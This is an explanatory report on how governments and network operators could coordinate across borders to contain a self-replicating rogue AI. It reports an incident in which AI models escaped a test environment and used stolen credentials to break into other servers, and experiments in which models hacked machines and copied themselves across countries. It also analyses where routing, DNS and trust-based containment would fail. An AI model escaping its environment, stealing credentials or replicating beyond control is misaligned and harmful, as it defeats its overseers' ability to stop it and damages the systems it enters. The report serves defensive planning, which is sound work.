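# Cross-border coordination for internet-scale emergency containment

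## Who runs the internet and what emergency containment would ask of them

Emergency containment on the internet means stopping a threat from spreading or communicating, whether by blocking a single address or cutting off a whole network. Security staff do small-scale containment every day on systems they run. A large, fast-moving threat is harder to contain because the machines, cables and name systems it uses belong to thousands of organizations in different countries, and many of them would have to act together within hours. The threat drawing the most attention lately is rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Vermeer (2025) used roughly that definition in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the research organization RAND that considers whether the United States could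 shut down the global internet on its own.

Suppose an AI system is copying itself across servers in twenty countries. It rented some of them with stolen payment details and broke into the rest, and each new copy searches for more servers to take over. A security team at one cloud company notices at two in the morning. Someone has to decide within hours what to disconnect, but nobody has authority over more than a fraction of the machines.

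No AI system has done this yet, though parts of it have happened. AI systems have broken into other people's computers and broken out of their test environments, but full escape remains hypothetical, according to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, the Associated Press reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026).

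An AI model has copied itself across borders in a test. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, described an experiment by Palisade Research, a US group, with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor. After a single prompt, the model found a flaw in a remote computer, stole login details, transferred its own files and started a working copy, which attacked the next machine. The copies spread through Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, and the researchers foresaw a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut such an agent down, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

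Palisade stopped the chain after three stages, which took about 54 minutes each on average. If every copy made one more copy at that pace, a single copy would become about 100 in six hours and about 11,000 in twelve. This calculation is not a forecast, because Palisade had planted the flaws, real networks have monitoring, and the model succeeded in only a third of its attempts. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it too soon to panic. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its tests, in which it broke in and installed Qwen. Expensive hardware may also be becoming less necessary. Kovacs (2026), in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, reported experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable models. Whatever the true rate, if the copies keep doubling, responders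 who take twelve hours to decide instead of six would face far more of them.

### The organizations and their switches

Nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks that one organization controls under a single routing policy. A university, a bank or a phone company can be one. The weekly routing report of June 20, 2026, on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list for network operators, counted 78,756 of them. Only 11,115 were carriers, meaning they carried traffic for others. The largest carriers, called Tier 1, reach the whole internet without paying another network.

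Autonomous systems find each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). *BGP in 2025* (2026), published by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how it works. A network announces to its neighbors the blocks of addresses it can reach. Each neighbor compares the new path with the ones it already holds. If the new path is better, the neighbor stores it and announces it onward, with itself as the next hop. When a network receives a withdrawal, it first looks for another stored path to the same addresses, and passes the withdrawal on only if it finds none. This matters for containment because a dangerous network stays reachable after one carrier drops it, as long as any other carrier still offers a path. There is also no single map for checking whether the network has been isolated, since every network has a slightly different set of routes.

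A carrier can configure its routers to discard traffic to or from chosen addresses, refuse a neighbor's route announcements, or disconnect a customer.

Many networks hand traffic to one another directly at sites called internet exchange points. Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* explains that these sites keep local traffic from having to travel abroad and back over an expensive international link. Vermeer cited an Internet Society figure of more than 1,500 exchanges, but the Internet Society (2025) arrived at a lower total after changing its method that September. One database in Internet Society (2025) slides listed 1,102. An exchange operator can switch off a member's port, but this usually leaves other paths for traffic because big networks also connect to each other privately.

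Cloud providers rent out computers, so they can act on the threat most directly. A provider can freeze a running machine, keep its disk for investigators and lock the account that started it. But it can do this only for its own customers, and many of the machines in the twenty-country case would be office servers that no cloud company controls.

People reach most services by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates those names into numerical addresses. Registrars sell names to customers, and a domain registry keeps the master list for each ending. The US company Verisign is the registry for .com. Either a registrar or a registry can suspend a name so that it no longer leads to an address. The root servers sit above the registries and point to the list for each ending. Vermeer counted 13 root servers, run by 12 organizations through nearly 2,000 copies worldwide. Computers along the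 way store DNS answers temporarily, so a change at the top takes time to reach everyone. A program that already has the numerical address can connect without DNS.

Finally, the five regional address registries hand out blocks of addresses and assign numbers to autonomous systems. They also run a certificate system that lets the holder of a block sign a statement naming the network entitled to announce it. In the June report, 705,032 of 1,058,575 routes had a valid statement and 352,242 had none. The registries are poorly suited to cutting off routes in an emergency, because deleting a statement only leaves the route without one, and networks generally accept such routes. To make the route invalid, the registry would have to sign a statement naming a different network, and then only the networks that check these statements would drop the route.

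### From one password to a whole country

These switches allow containment at very different scales. The times below are rough and exclude the time needed to reach a decision, which is normally the slowest part.

| Action | Who can do it | How fast it works | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them | Seconds to minutes | Old ones stay dead; owners must issue and install new ones |
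| Suspend a cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | Easily, if the provider froze the machines and did not delete them |
| Block an address | Any network, for its own traffic | Minutes | Easily, but each network must lift its own block |
| Suspend a domain | Its registrar or registry | Minutes at the source, up to a few days everywhere | Simple to order, with the same lag |
| Drop a network's routes | The carriers that connect it | Minutes | Minutes technically; customers may have left |
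| Cut a country's links | Its carriers and cable operators, usually on government orders | Minutes to hours | Hours to days, with heavy damage meanwhile |

Revoking credentials is the gentlest of these measures, but the best-documented recent cases show that many stolen credentials can remain usable. In September 2025 a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud infected npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The worm searched each machine for keys to GitHub, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so victims had to cancel stolen keys with four different companies. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub credits timely action by the company and volunteer maintainers with preventing an endless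 stream of attacks. A second wave still followed, and in early December more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid, according to figures from the security firm Wiz cited in Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025).

npm took the blunt option only on May 19, 2026, after a related worm. It cancelled every token that allowed publishing without a second login step, whether or not anyone had stolen it. Some automated publishing failed until maintainers replaced their tokens, as VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* recounts. That seems a modest price. It was also a decision that one company could take about its own tokens.

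Suspending an account is nearly as quick, but it harms a legitimate customer much more. Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before cutting off its hosting in January 2021, and Parler needed roughly a month to come back with another host. In the rogue AI case, some suspended accounts would belong to the AI's victims, and the suspensions would take their shops and clinics offline.

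An address block meant for one country can spread to others. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to a carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on. It then spread through the normal operation of BGP, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

The usual problem with taking down domains is collateral damage. In February 2011, US authorities seized mooo.com while pursuing child abuse material, and also took down about 84,000 unrelated sites on its subdomains. They reversed the order within days, but cached DNS records kept sending some visitors to the seizure notice for a while longer.

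Carriers have dropped whole networks too. In November 2008 two of them disconnected McColo, a California hosting company that housed the control servers of several large spam operations, and worldwide spam almost immediately fell by more than half. Days later McColo briefly came back through a third carrier, long enough for its customers to move some of their operations elsewhere. Because BGP uses an alternative path when one is available, every carrier that could carry McColo's traffic had to refuse it, and the third had either not yet heard about the disconnection or not yet agreed to join it.

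At the extreme, Egypt's government ordered its internet providers off the network in late January 2011. Most of the country's routes disappeared in well under an hour and stayed down for about five days. A government can do this quickly where a few companies in a few buildings carry most of the traffic. Egypt lost routes again in July 2025, this time by accident, when fire broke out in a single telecommunications building in Cairo. APNIC noted that the fire also halted trading on the stock exchange, which gives some idea of the damage a deliberate shutdown would do. In the twenty-country case, a deliberate shutdown would also leave the copies inside the country running and able to communicate with each other.

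### Six steps, each with its own way to fail

A joint action against the AI system in the opening case would have six steps: detect, attribute, authenticate the order, authorize, execute and restore. Coordination can fail at any step, and acting quickly at one does little to make up for a delay at another.

Detection comes first, and it has often been slow. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat product of the firm Salesloft, to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Google Threat Intelligence Group dated the theft from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesloft cut every connection between Drift and Salesforce on August 20, Security Affairs reported in *Google: Salesloft Drift breach hits all integrations*. It could have done so at any time in the twelve days after the theft began. A self-copying model may be easier to spot because of its size.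 The Qwen model in Palisade's test takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A transfer that large would stand out on a small office server, but could pass for routine work in a data center. Companies would also need to share what they see, since twenty of them might each notice one odd transfer without any of them seeing a pattern.

Attribution means establishing who or what is behind the attack, which determines whom to call. Police handle a criminal gang, while diplomats and soldiers respond to a state operation. For a runaway model, the developer may be the most useful party, because its engineers know what the files look like and how the system behaves. The evidence may fit all three for hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on this problem, in which a simulated US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack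 by rogue AI agents. Even the label "rogue" can be disputed. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in this year's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was lax.

Next, the people who can disconnect networks must know that a request is real. An engineer on the night shift at a carrier in São Paulo might receive a message, apparently from a foreign government, asking her to drop a network with two million customers. If she obeys too readily, anyone who can forge such a message can knock networks offline without a worm. But if she insists on checking through channels that open at nine, the copies can keep spreading overnight.

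Even a genuine request needs approval from someone with the authority to grant it. A cloud provider can usually suspend its own customer under its terms of service. A carrier that drops another company's network may breach its contracts and, in some countries, the law, so the engineer on night duty probably cannot make that decision alone. If twenty countries are involved, the full response will take at least as long as the slowest approval.

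Responders have to act almost simultaneously. If 11,000 copies are doubling every 54 minutes, as in the earlier calculation, and responders remove nine in ten, the survivors are back at 11,000 in about three hours. The order of their actions also matters. If a provider shuts down machines before anyone cancels the stolen passwords, the remaining copies can still log in somewhere else.

Restoring service tends to get the least thought, and it can fail for simple reasons. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers took their own network off the internet with a faulty maintenance command. Reconnecting it took about six hours, partly because their usual repair tools ran on the same network. A joint containment action would leave thousands of blocks and suspensions at companies that do not share records. Somebody would have to judge that the last copy was gone, convince each company, and know which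 blocks to ask it to lift.

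## Why no single government can isolate the network

The twenty-country case would be far simpler if one government could handle it by itself. The United States is the obvious candidate because many of the largest cloud companies are based there, and Vermeer examined whether it could act alone. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened both human well-being on a broad scale and the survival of the US government. He considered only measures that might work globally and that the United States might carry out on its own at short notice.

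One option Vermeer described for stopping a rogue AI was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics on the ground. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how many data centers would survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the first explosion for an attack. Another option was to release specialized AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it. Such programs are speculative and might also escape control. The remaining option, shutting down the internet, at least relies on things that operators already know how to do. Vermeer described three methods, which use routes, names and physical connections, and each would require a different group of people to comply.

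### Carriers and their routes

In the first method, every Tier 1 carrier withdraws its routes at nearly the same time, so neighboring networks may find no other path. Vermeer expected this to make nearly the entire internet unreachable. He also described a version in which the carriers block all routes and ignore their neighbors' withdrawals, which would make the outage worse and longer. A carrier accidentally ignored withdrawals this way during a major outage in 2020.

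The US government could not order all of this. There is no official list of Tier 1 carriers, but ranking carriers by their number of customer networks shows roughly which ones qualify. Vermeer thought most of them were probably outside the United States. Arelion, for example, is Swedish, and Tata Communications is Indian. If only the American carriers obeyed, they might mainly cut the United States off from everyone else, while the AI's copies in the other nineteen countries could still reach each other.

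To have the effect that Vermeer described, the carriers would also have to stop passing on routes for the networks that pay them, as well as taking their own addresses offline. *Shaping the Internet* (2018), a study of exchange points, found that Tier 1 carriers announced only about 10% of the internet's addresses themselves but reached about 99% of them directly or through their customers. The two carriers that disconnected McColo each gave up one bad customer, but in this case each carrier would have to give up all its customers, including hospitals and banks.

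Even if every Tier 1 carrier cooperated, much of the internet would stay connected. In *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, Arnold, He and colleagues (2020) calculated that the big cloud providers could reach over 76% of the internet without going through Tier 1 carriers or the Tier 2 carriers just below them. This makes containment harder, because some of the best hardware for a rogue AI is in the clouds. Many smaller networks can also bypass the big carriers. In *Unpacking a flattened Internet*, Arnold (2020) counted 8,374 networks that could each reach at least 1,000 others without those carriers, whereas only 51 networks had that many direct and indirect customers.

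Vermeer's routing plan depends on the AI being unable to set up fast connections through smaller carriers and private networks, and he conceded that a highly capable AI might set them up. Monitoring systems would also detect the large change in routes that the plan requires, and some networks would probably filter or reverse it automatically.

His paper puts the number of autonomous systems at about 200,000, which is much too high. The October 17, 2026, report on RIPE's mailing list counted 79,532 in the routing table. Including unused network numbers would not close the gap. The registries had allocated 51,733 of the newer, longer numbers, and only about 64,500 of the older, shorter ones can exist, so the total cannot be much above 116,000. The correction does not make the job much easier, because roughly 11,000 systems carry traffic for others, far too many to telephone overnight.

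### What revoking a certificate does

Vermeer suggested that, instead of winning over the carriers one by one, whoever controlled the regional address registries' certificate system could revoke the Tier 1 carriers' certificates so that other networks rejected their routes. He took the idea from *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017), which says that revocation "effectively makes the prefix [a block of addresses] invisible". However, the paper analyzes BGPsec, a stricter form of BGP in which each network signs every route it passes on. To save space, it also assumes that every network uses BGPsec and cannot fall back on ordinary BGP.

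As of May 2025, no network used BGPsec in production, according to APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025). Without any adoption there would be no such effect, and Vermeer acknowledged that even limited adoption would reduce it.

Many networks do run a simpler check, which compares each route with the address holders' signed statements. A route is "valid" if a statement matches it, "invalid" if statements cover those addresses but none matches, and "not found" if no statement covers them. *Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager* (Kent and Ma, 2017) describes what happens when somebody deletes or revokes these records. Revoking one statement normally leaves its route "not found". Revoking a certificate higher up normally does the same to the routes of every statement below it, so a single act could change the status of many routes.

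Yet almost all of them would keep working. *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Bush, 2014) sets out the standard advice to operators, which is to prefer valid routes but keep using those whose status is "not found". A network that refused "not found" routes would lose 45% of the routing table, by the count in the October report.

Revoking a statement does more harm when a second statement for the same addresses names a different network, because the route then becomes invalid. Bush advised operators to drop invalid routes or give them very low preference. A registry that did this deliberately would affect only the networks that check whether routes are valid. APNIC (2026) put average uptake of this check at 26.6% worldwide, with no more than 5% across much of Asia and at least half in Australia and Myanmar. The change would also reach these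 networks at different times, because each refreshes its copy of the records on its own schedule. Undoing it could also be slow. Kent and Ma thought quick repair unlikely where the law had forced a registry to act.

There is also no single master certificate to take over. Each of the five registries has its own, and their headquarters are in the United States, the Netherlands, Australia, Uruguay and Mauritius.

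Registries may gain more power over routing in future. Goldberg and Forrest (2014), in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure*, pointed out that security systems such as RPKI add central points of control to a network with a decentralized design. Snijders (2026), in *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*, counted 23% more signed statements at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of networks with a newer kind of record, which lists the carriers a network buys service from, rose from 87 to 556. If most networks eventually check such records and reject routes that fail, a registry will be able to disrupt a route much more than it can today. Even so, a government with one cooperative registry would control only that registry's share of the world's addresses.

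### The root servers

The name system looks more promising for the United States. Nine of the 12 organizations that run root servers have their headquarters there, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If the 12 operators shut down all 13 servers, computers could no longer use the root to find .com, .de or any other domain ending. Vermeer thought this might be easier than going through the carriers.

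The nine American operators could not shut down the name system alone, because every root server holds the same list and can answer any query about it. Names would keep working as long as the three foreign operators kept their servers running and could handle the extra load. Each American operator would also have to shut down its share of the nearly 2,000 server copies worldwide. Some might refuse. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the name system and runs one of the root servers, refused Ukraine's 2022 request to cut off Russia.

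Even a complete shutdown of the DNS root would take a day or two to have its full effect. When someone in Nairobi opens a .com site, her internet provider's DNS server may have to ask the root which machines handle .com before it can query them. It stores the root's answer for a fixed time, so it can look up other .com names without asking the root again. Rothenberger and colleagues found that two kinds of root records that servers use to check signatures have lifetimes of 24 and 48 hours. Vermeer expected most lookups to fail after about a day.

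The failures would build up gradually because DNS servers stored their answers at different times. If an answer lasts 24 hours and those times are evenly spread, three-quarters of the servers would still have a usable answer six hours after the shutdown, and half would after twelve. At the pace of Palisade's test, one copy of the AI would have become about 11,000 by then. Some network administrators also keep a copy of the entire root list and could go on using it.

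Shutting down DNS might hurt the public more than the AI. Most people need domain names to use the internet, but the AI's copies could reach each other without them if they stored each other's numerical addresses.

The name system has one truly central point, the single root key that begins the chain of digital signatures on many DNS records. Anyone who corrupted or replaced that key could cause servers that check signatures to reject valid answers. Vermeer set this option aside because too few servers check signatures. In 2017, Rothenberger and colleagues reported that roughly 13% of queries had a signature check and that ICANN's emergency procedure was to publish a temporary replacement key within 48 hours.

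### Exchange points and cables

The third method is to physically disconnect the network. Vermeer cited a database listing more than 1,000 exchange points where at least two networks connect, and another listing more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Those cables reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents. The people who would have to comply include exchange operators, data center owners, cable companies and the on-shift staff with access to the equipment.

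He thought it would be physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in any useful time. He estimated that the job would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among countries. Blowing up the exchanges or cutting their power would not remove the need for agreement, because there are probably too many exchanges, and a large one may have equipment in several buildings. Even if every exchange went down, traffic would probably slow but not stop.

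### How much agreement is enough

All three methods require many organizations to cooperate, and the chance that all of them will falls quickly as their number grows. Suppose 20 carriers must withdraw their routes, and each has a 95% chance of doing so in time, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 comply in time is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 95% chance that all 20 comply, each carrier would need about a 99.7% chance of doing so.

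The result is very different if 80% of the carriers, or 16 of the 20, are enough:

| Chance that each carrier complies | Chance that all 20 do | Chance that at least 16 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 1% | 63% |
| 60% | Under 0.01% | 5% |

95% seems high for a request to shut down one's own business in the middle of the night, so the lower rows may be more accurate.

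The assumption that carriers decide independently is also doubtful, because carriers in the same country answer to the same government. If four of the 20 carriers are in countries that forbid them to take part, all the others must comply to reach the target of 16. If each has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 44%. If a fifth carrier is forbidden to take part, the target is out of reach. Shared influences can also help. In the most favorable case, all 20 carriers follow the same trusted adviser, so either all of them act or none do, and the chance of full compliance rises from 36% to 95%.

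Whether 16 carriers are enough depends on the goal. To isolate a network, every carrier that could take its traffic has to refuse, as McColo's brief return through a third carrier showed. Slowing traffic requires fewer carriers to agree, because those that stayed up would have to carry everyone else's traffic and could run short of capacity.

### What a small coalition could do

A few willing countries might be able to slow the network down. Vermeer named exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, among the few that carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. He thought disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He also cited an estimate that 50% to 70% of all traffic in 2016 passed through the data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia. That figure is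 a decade old and hard to verify, but traffic is concentrated. In 2025 the average route passed through fewer networks than the year before, which Geoff Huston described in *BGP in 2025* as part of a trend toward a more centralized network.

The five exchanges are in five countries, few enough for their governments to coordinate on a single phone call. An agreement among them would be much easier to reach than one covering every carrier in the world. If ten exchange operators each had a 95% chance of complying, all ten would comply about 60% of the time, and nine would still be enough to cause most of the disruption.

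Network congestion could give responders hours to act if every copy of a model were still on one continent. The 54-gigabyte model from Palisade's test could cross an ocean in about seven minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If congestion cut the speed to ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take twelve hours.

In the twenty-country case, though, the copies have already crossed borders. They could keep multiplying within each region at close to full speed, and the short messages they need to coordinate would fit through almost any surviving connection. Disrupting most traffic is also easier than breaking most connections, because much of the internet's volume is video, which an AI can do without.

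Much of the network would still be running, including satellite links and most connections inside countries. Vermeer also pointed to private connections between networks and the fiber lines and undersea cables that large content companies own, none of which depend on public exchanges. An AI on rented cloud servers might therefore keep a fast connection to the same company's data centers abroad, while a hospital with one local internet provider lost access to its records. Closing the cloud company's private links would require that company's cooperation.

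A slowdown would not delete any copies of the AI either. Vermeer argued that all three methods would at best contain the AI, and that people would have to remove it by other means. Those people usually log in to machines remotely, and many of their phone calls travel over the same networks the coalition would have just disrupted.

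## How network operators coordinate through personal trust

For more than twenty years, engineers at rival network companies have helped each other block dangerous traffic, mostly through private mailing lists and chat groups. They need this help because no network can secure even its own routing without its neighbors (The Internet Protocol Journal, 2025), and those neighbors vary widely in staff and skill. People in the field call these groups trust communities. Members vouch for new ones, and each member acts on their own network with the authority their job already gives them, but can't order other members to act.

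In the twenty-country case, these engineers could start blocking traffic long before most governments had held a meeting, though how much they would achieve is harder to predict.

### Getting in

The best-documented trust community is NSP-SEC (network service provider security), a mailing list. *NSP Security List* (2002), the message announcing it, restricted membership to people who were actively dealing with security incidents. NSP-SEC asked applicants on its membership page whether they logged in to routers themselves to stop attacks or could tell someone else to. At least two members had to vouch for each applicant, one of them from a different company, and the other members then had 48 hours to raise doubts. Members could not forward a message, even to a colleague, without the writer's permission. Because people change jobs, the moderators had some members vetted again from time to time.

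*Secrecy vs. Openness* (Schmidt, 2014), a study based on 27 interviews with people who had handled security emergencies, found that members answered for the newcomers they vouched for and could lose their own standing if one misbehaved. In return, members got unusual cooperation. One interviewee said NSP-SEC members had to be able to ask a competitor to take something down and know that it would happen, without further evidence or argument. He said they trusted each other more than they trusted their employers or co-workers.

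NSP-SEC was one of several arrangements, some private and some open to anyone:

| Group | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSP-SEC | Private list for engineers who can block traffic; about 250 members in Schmidt's account | Retired by July 2025 |
| Ops-Trust | Large pool of vetted security experts, formed after the Conficker worm | Unclear from outside |
| NANOG | Open meetings and mailing list for North American network operators | Active as of 2025 |
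| DNS-OARC | Forum for operators of large DNS servers, including the root servers | Active as of 2025 |
| INOC-DBA | Phone network on which an engineer dials another network's number to reach its staff; about 1,300 organizations in Schmidt's account | Unclear; many lines may go unanswered |

Barry Greene, who closed NSP-SEC, explained on NANOG's mailing list that most of its veterans had moved to more effective tools and groups. Greene (2025) suggested that newcomers start with the network security group at FIRST, the worldwide association of incident response teams. A post on his website, Senki, describes how 29 organizations worked together to disrupt several attackers' infrastructure through a group with the strictest rules on sharing. So operators still coordinate through trusted groups without NSP-SEC, the best-known list, but an official with an urgent warning would now have trouble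 finding out where to send it.

### How a blocking request travels

Suppose an engineer in Helsinki discovers that the AI's copies on her network all contact one server at a hosting company in Brazil. She posts the server's address and autonomous system number to a private list, along with the connection times and a sample of the traffic. Other members check their own records for the same pattern. If one of them works for the Brazilian company, he can disconnect the server, which may resolve the problem. If nobody does, members try to reach the company's carriers. Meanwhile, members can set their own networks to discard traffic to the server. Those who act are supposed to tell the others, who otherwise can't tell whether anyone has done anything.

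Operators usually discard the traffic with remotely triggered blackholing. An engineer configures every router at the edge of her network in advance to throw away anything headed for a dummy address. In an emergency, she changes one central router, which announces to the others over BGP that the path to the dangerous server runs through the dummy address. They start dropping traffic to the server, usually within seconds. The server can still send packets out through other networks, but it gets no replies from hers, which almost every ordinary connection needs.

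A network can also ask its neighbors to discard traffic to one of its addresses. RFC 7999, a technical standard from 2016, reserved a label for this request, 65535:666, which the network attaches to the route for that address. A neighbor should honor the request only if it has agreed to accept such labels and the address lies in a block that the requesting network may announce. It should also keep the route from spreading further. Operators use this mainly against floods of junk traffic, making the targeted address completely unreachable to protect the rest of the victim's network.

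The ownership check prevents a lot of abuse, but it also makes the label nearly useless against someone else's machine. The engineer in Helsinki has no right to announce a Brazilian address, so her neighbors' routers should ignore her label. The Brazilian company could send a valid request, but if it were willing to, it could simply switch off the server. She has to persuade the other operators to help, which is much easier if they know her.

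On February 24, 2008, a blackhole route leaked from Pakistan Telecom and diverted YouTube traffic. At 18:47 UTC, the company announced a block of 256 YouTube addresses. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 that included them, but routers follow the more specific route, so traffic for those 256 addresses went to Pakistan. YouTube recovered some of the traffic by announcing the same 256 addresses at 20:07. At 20:18 it also announced them as two blocks of 128, though many networks ignore blocks that small. The problem ended at 21:01, after 2 hours and 14 minutes, when the Hong Kong carrier PCCW withdrew the routes it had accepted from Pakistan Telecom.

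Engineers in several countries fixed a worldwide outage in an evening without waiting for a court or a treaty. However, the routing records do not show who called whom, so the incident provides little evidence about the role of personal trust. It was also an easy case, because anyone could see which network had announced the false route and hardly anyone outside Pakistan wanted to keep it.

### Slammer left no time to organize

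The Slammer worm, which appeared at about 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, spread much faster. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and was small enough to fit in a single packet. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached about 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, before anyone could have met to coordinate a response. It eventually infected at least 75,000 machines.

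Operators could still stop the flood of packets that was choking their networks. According to slides from a RIPE meeting, NSP-SEC members had captured a worm's packets, worked out how it spread and found a way to contain it by 4:00 a.m. Pacific Standard Time. The worm was probably Slammer, since the other big worm of 2003 came in August, when the Pacific coast was on daylight time. If so, they found a way to contain it within about six and a half hours of the outbreak.

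The worm sent all its packets to the same port, a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive a message. Few people needed to reach that port from outside, so a network operator could block it without upsetting many customers or asking anyone's permission.

A self-copying AI would spread more slowly but would be harder to filter. At the pace of Palisade's test, one copy would become about 150 in six and a half hours. If the AI copied itself over encrypted web connections, it would use the same port as most websites, so operators would have to block individual addresses. The list of addresses would change with every new copy.

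### Estonia needed an introduction

The attacks on Estonia began on the evening of April 27, 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. For about three weeks, attackers flooded banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic, much of it from rented networks of hijacked computers. The floods were modest even for 2007. The security firm Arbor Networks counted 128 attacks between May 3 and May 17, none above 95 megabits per second, though some Estonian experts thought it had seen only part of the traffic. But Estonia's connections were also small, and the online services of its two largest banks went down for 45 to 90 minutes.

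Schmidt's interviews show how much the response depended on who knew whom. The response went well within Estonia, where security staff at banks, internet providers and government agencies had cooperated for years and built trust over beer in the sauna. The national response team, CERT-EE, was little more than a year old, but it quickly became the hub of the response. Its partners moved government websites to stronger servers and blocked foreign traffic to sites under attack.

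As the floods grew, Estonia needed foreign carriers to stop the traffic closer to its source, but its engineers had few close contacts abroad. Members of the global security groups had already seen posts on Russian-language forums in April calling for an attack, but they and the Estonians still took about three weeks to set up direct channels.

The head of CERT-EE, Hillar Aarelaid, got into the operators' trusted circle partly by luck. In January he had emailed a request to attend a private security meeting in Seattle. The recipient associated Estonia with cybercrime and thought the request might be a joke, but admitted him anyway. There he met someone who would be in Tallinn on May 7 for a RIPE conference planned long before the attacks. That person introduced him to two leading figures among network operators. A few Estonians could then send lists of attacking addresses to groups such as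 NSP-SEC, whose members filtered the traffic on their own networks. One defender recalled that when the expected wave came on the night of May 8, "it was all routine."

That was eleven days after the first attack. Aarelaid ran a national response team, but that had not been enough to get people to listen to him, and he might have waited longer without the trip to Seattle. A team in a country with fewer contacts could face the same problem today while trying to contain a threat that doubles in under an hour.

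Estonia's foreign help was also fragile. Finland's national response team had been sending the lists of attacking addresses abroad until attackers hit it too. CERT-EE then had to take over the Finns' software and send the lists itself, though the worst was over by then.

### Conficker and the 50,000 names

The response to the Conficker worm is the closest precedent for the twenty-country case. Conficker appeared on November 21, 2008, and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. By the next morning, one monitoring system was detecting 115,000 infected computers an hour. Two detailed accounts of the response survive. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the response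 from inside ICANN. Both accounts come largely from participants, so their praise for the effort warrants some caution, but they are also frank about what went wrong.

Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and use it to send new instructions. Researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could also calculate the names, and they began registering them first. At one point a single company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. Piscitello described this as a precarious burden on one person.

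A conference again made it easier for the main participants to meet. On February 3, 2009, more than ten weeks after the worm appeared, they met in Atlanta, where many of them had come for an event on DNS security. The companies that ran .com, .org and several other domain endings agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN later waived its fees. The group had also worried about getting help from China, but the Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a local holiday ended.

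Later that month, the author released a version that, starting on April 1, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains. Most of these were country endings, such as .de. ICANN had no power to order their registries to act, and the group had less than three weeks to win them over. Some of the contact details on file were wrong or led to people who had no authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but most cooperated. According to the Rendon Group, defenders blocked all the names on April 1, although a few registries had warned that the request conflicted with local rules.

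The group had to be almost perfect. A computer infected with an early version tried all 250 names, so one missed name could give the malware's author access to every such machine online that day. The newer version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so each machine had a 1% chance of trying a given name. But if the group missed 100 names, or 0.2% of the day's list, and the author registered them all, the chance that a machine would try at least one was 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In March, the group missed three of the early version's names, mainly through human error. Nearly a million computers moved to the new version despite the group's efforts.

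On April 8, Conficker's author got around the blocks by sending an update directly between infected machines. Nobody used Conficker for the catastrophic attack that many had feared. Most members credited their work for that, but it is hard to be sure because nobody knows what the author intended.

Cleaning up the infected computers went badly, and members described it to the Rendon Group in phrases such as "complete failure." Piscitello cited an estimate that about seven million computers were still infected in October 2009, so the blocking had to continue. Schmidt found the group still producing lists years later, with nearly 18.5 million domain names for a single year. A plan to contain a rogue AI first and delete it later could run into the same problem. The AI could also be harder to contain, because Conficker needed instructions from its author to do anything new and a capable AI might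 not.

### Is this the real emergency channel?

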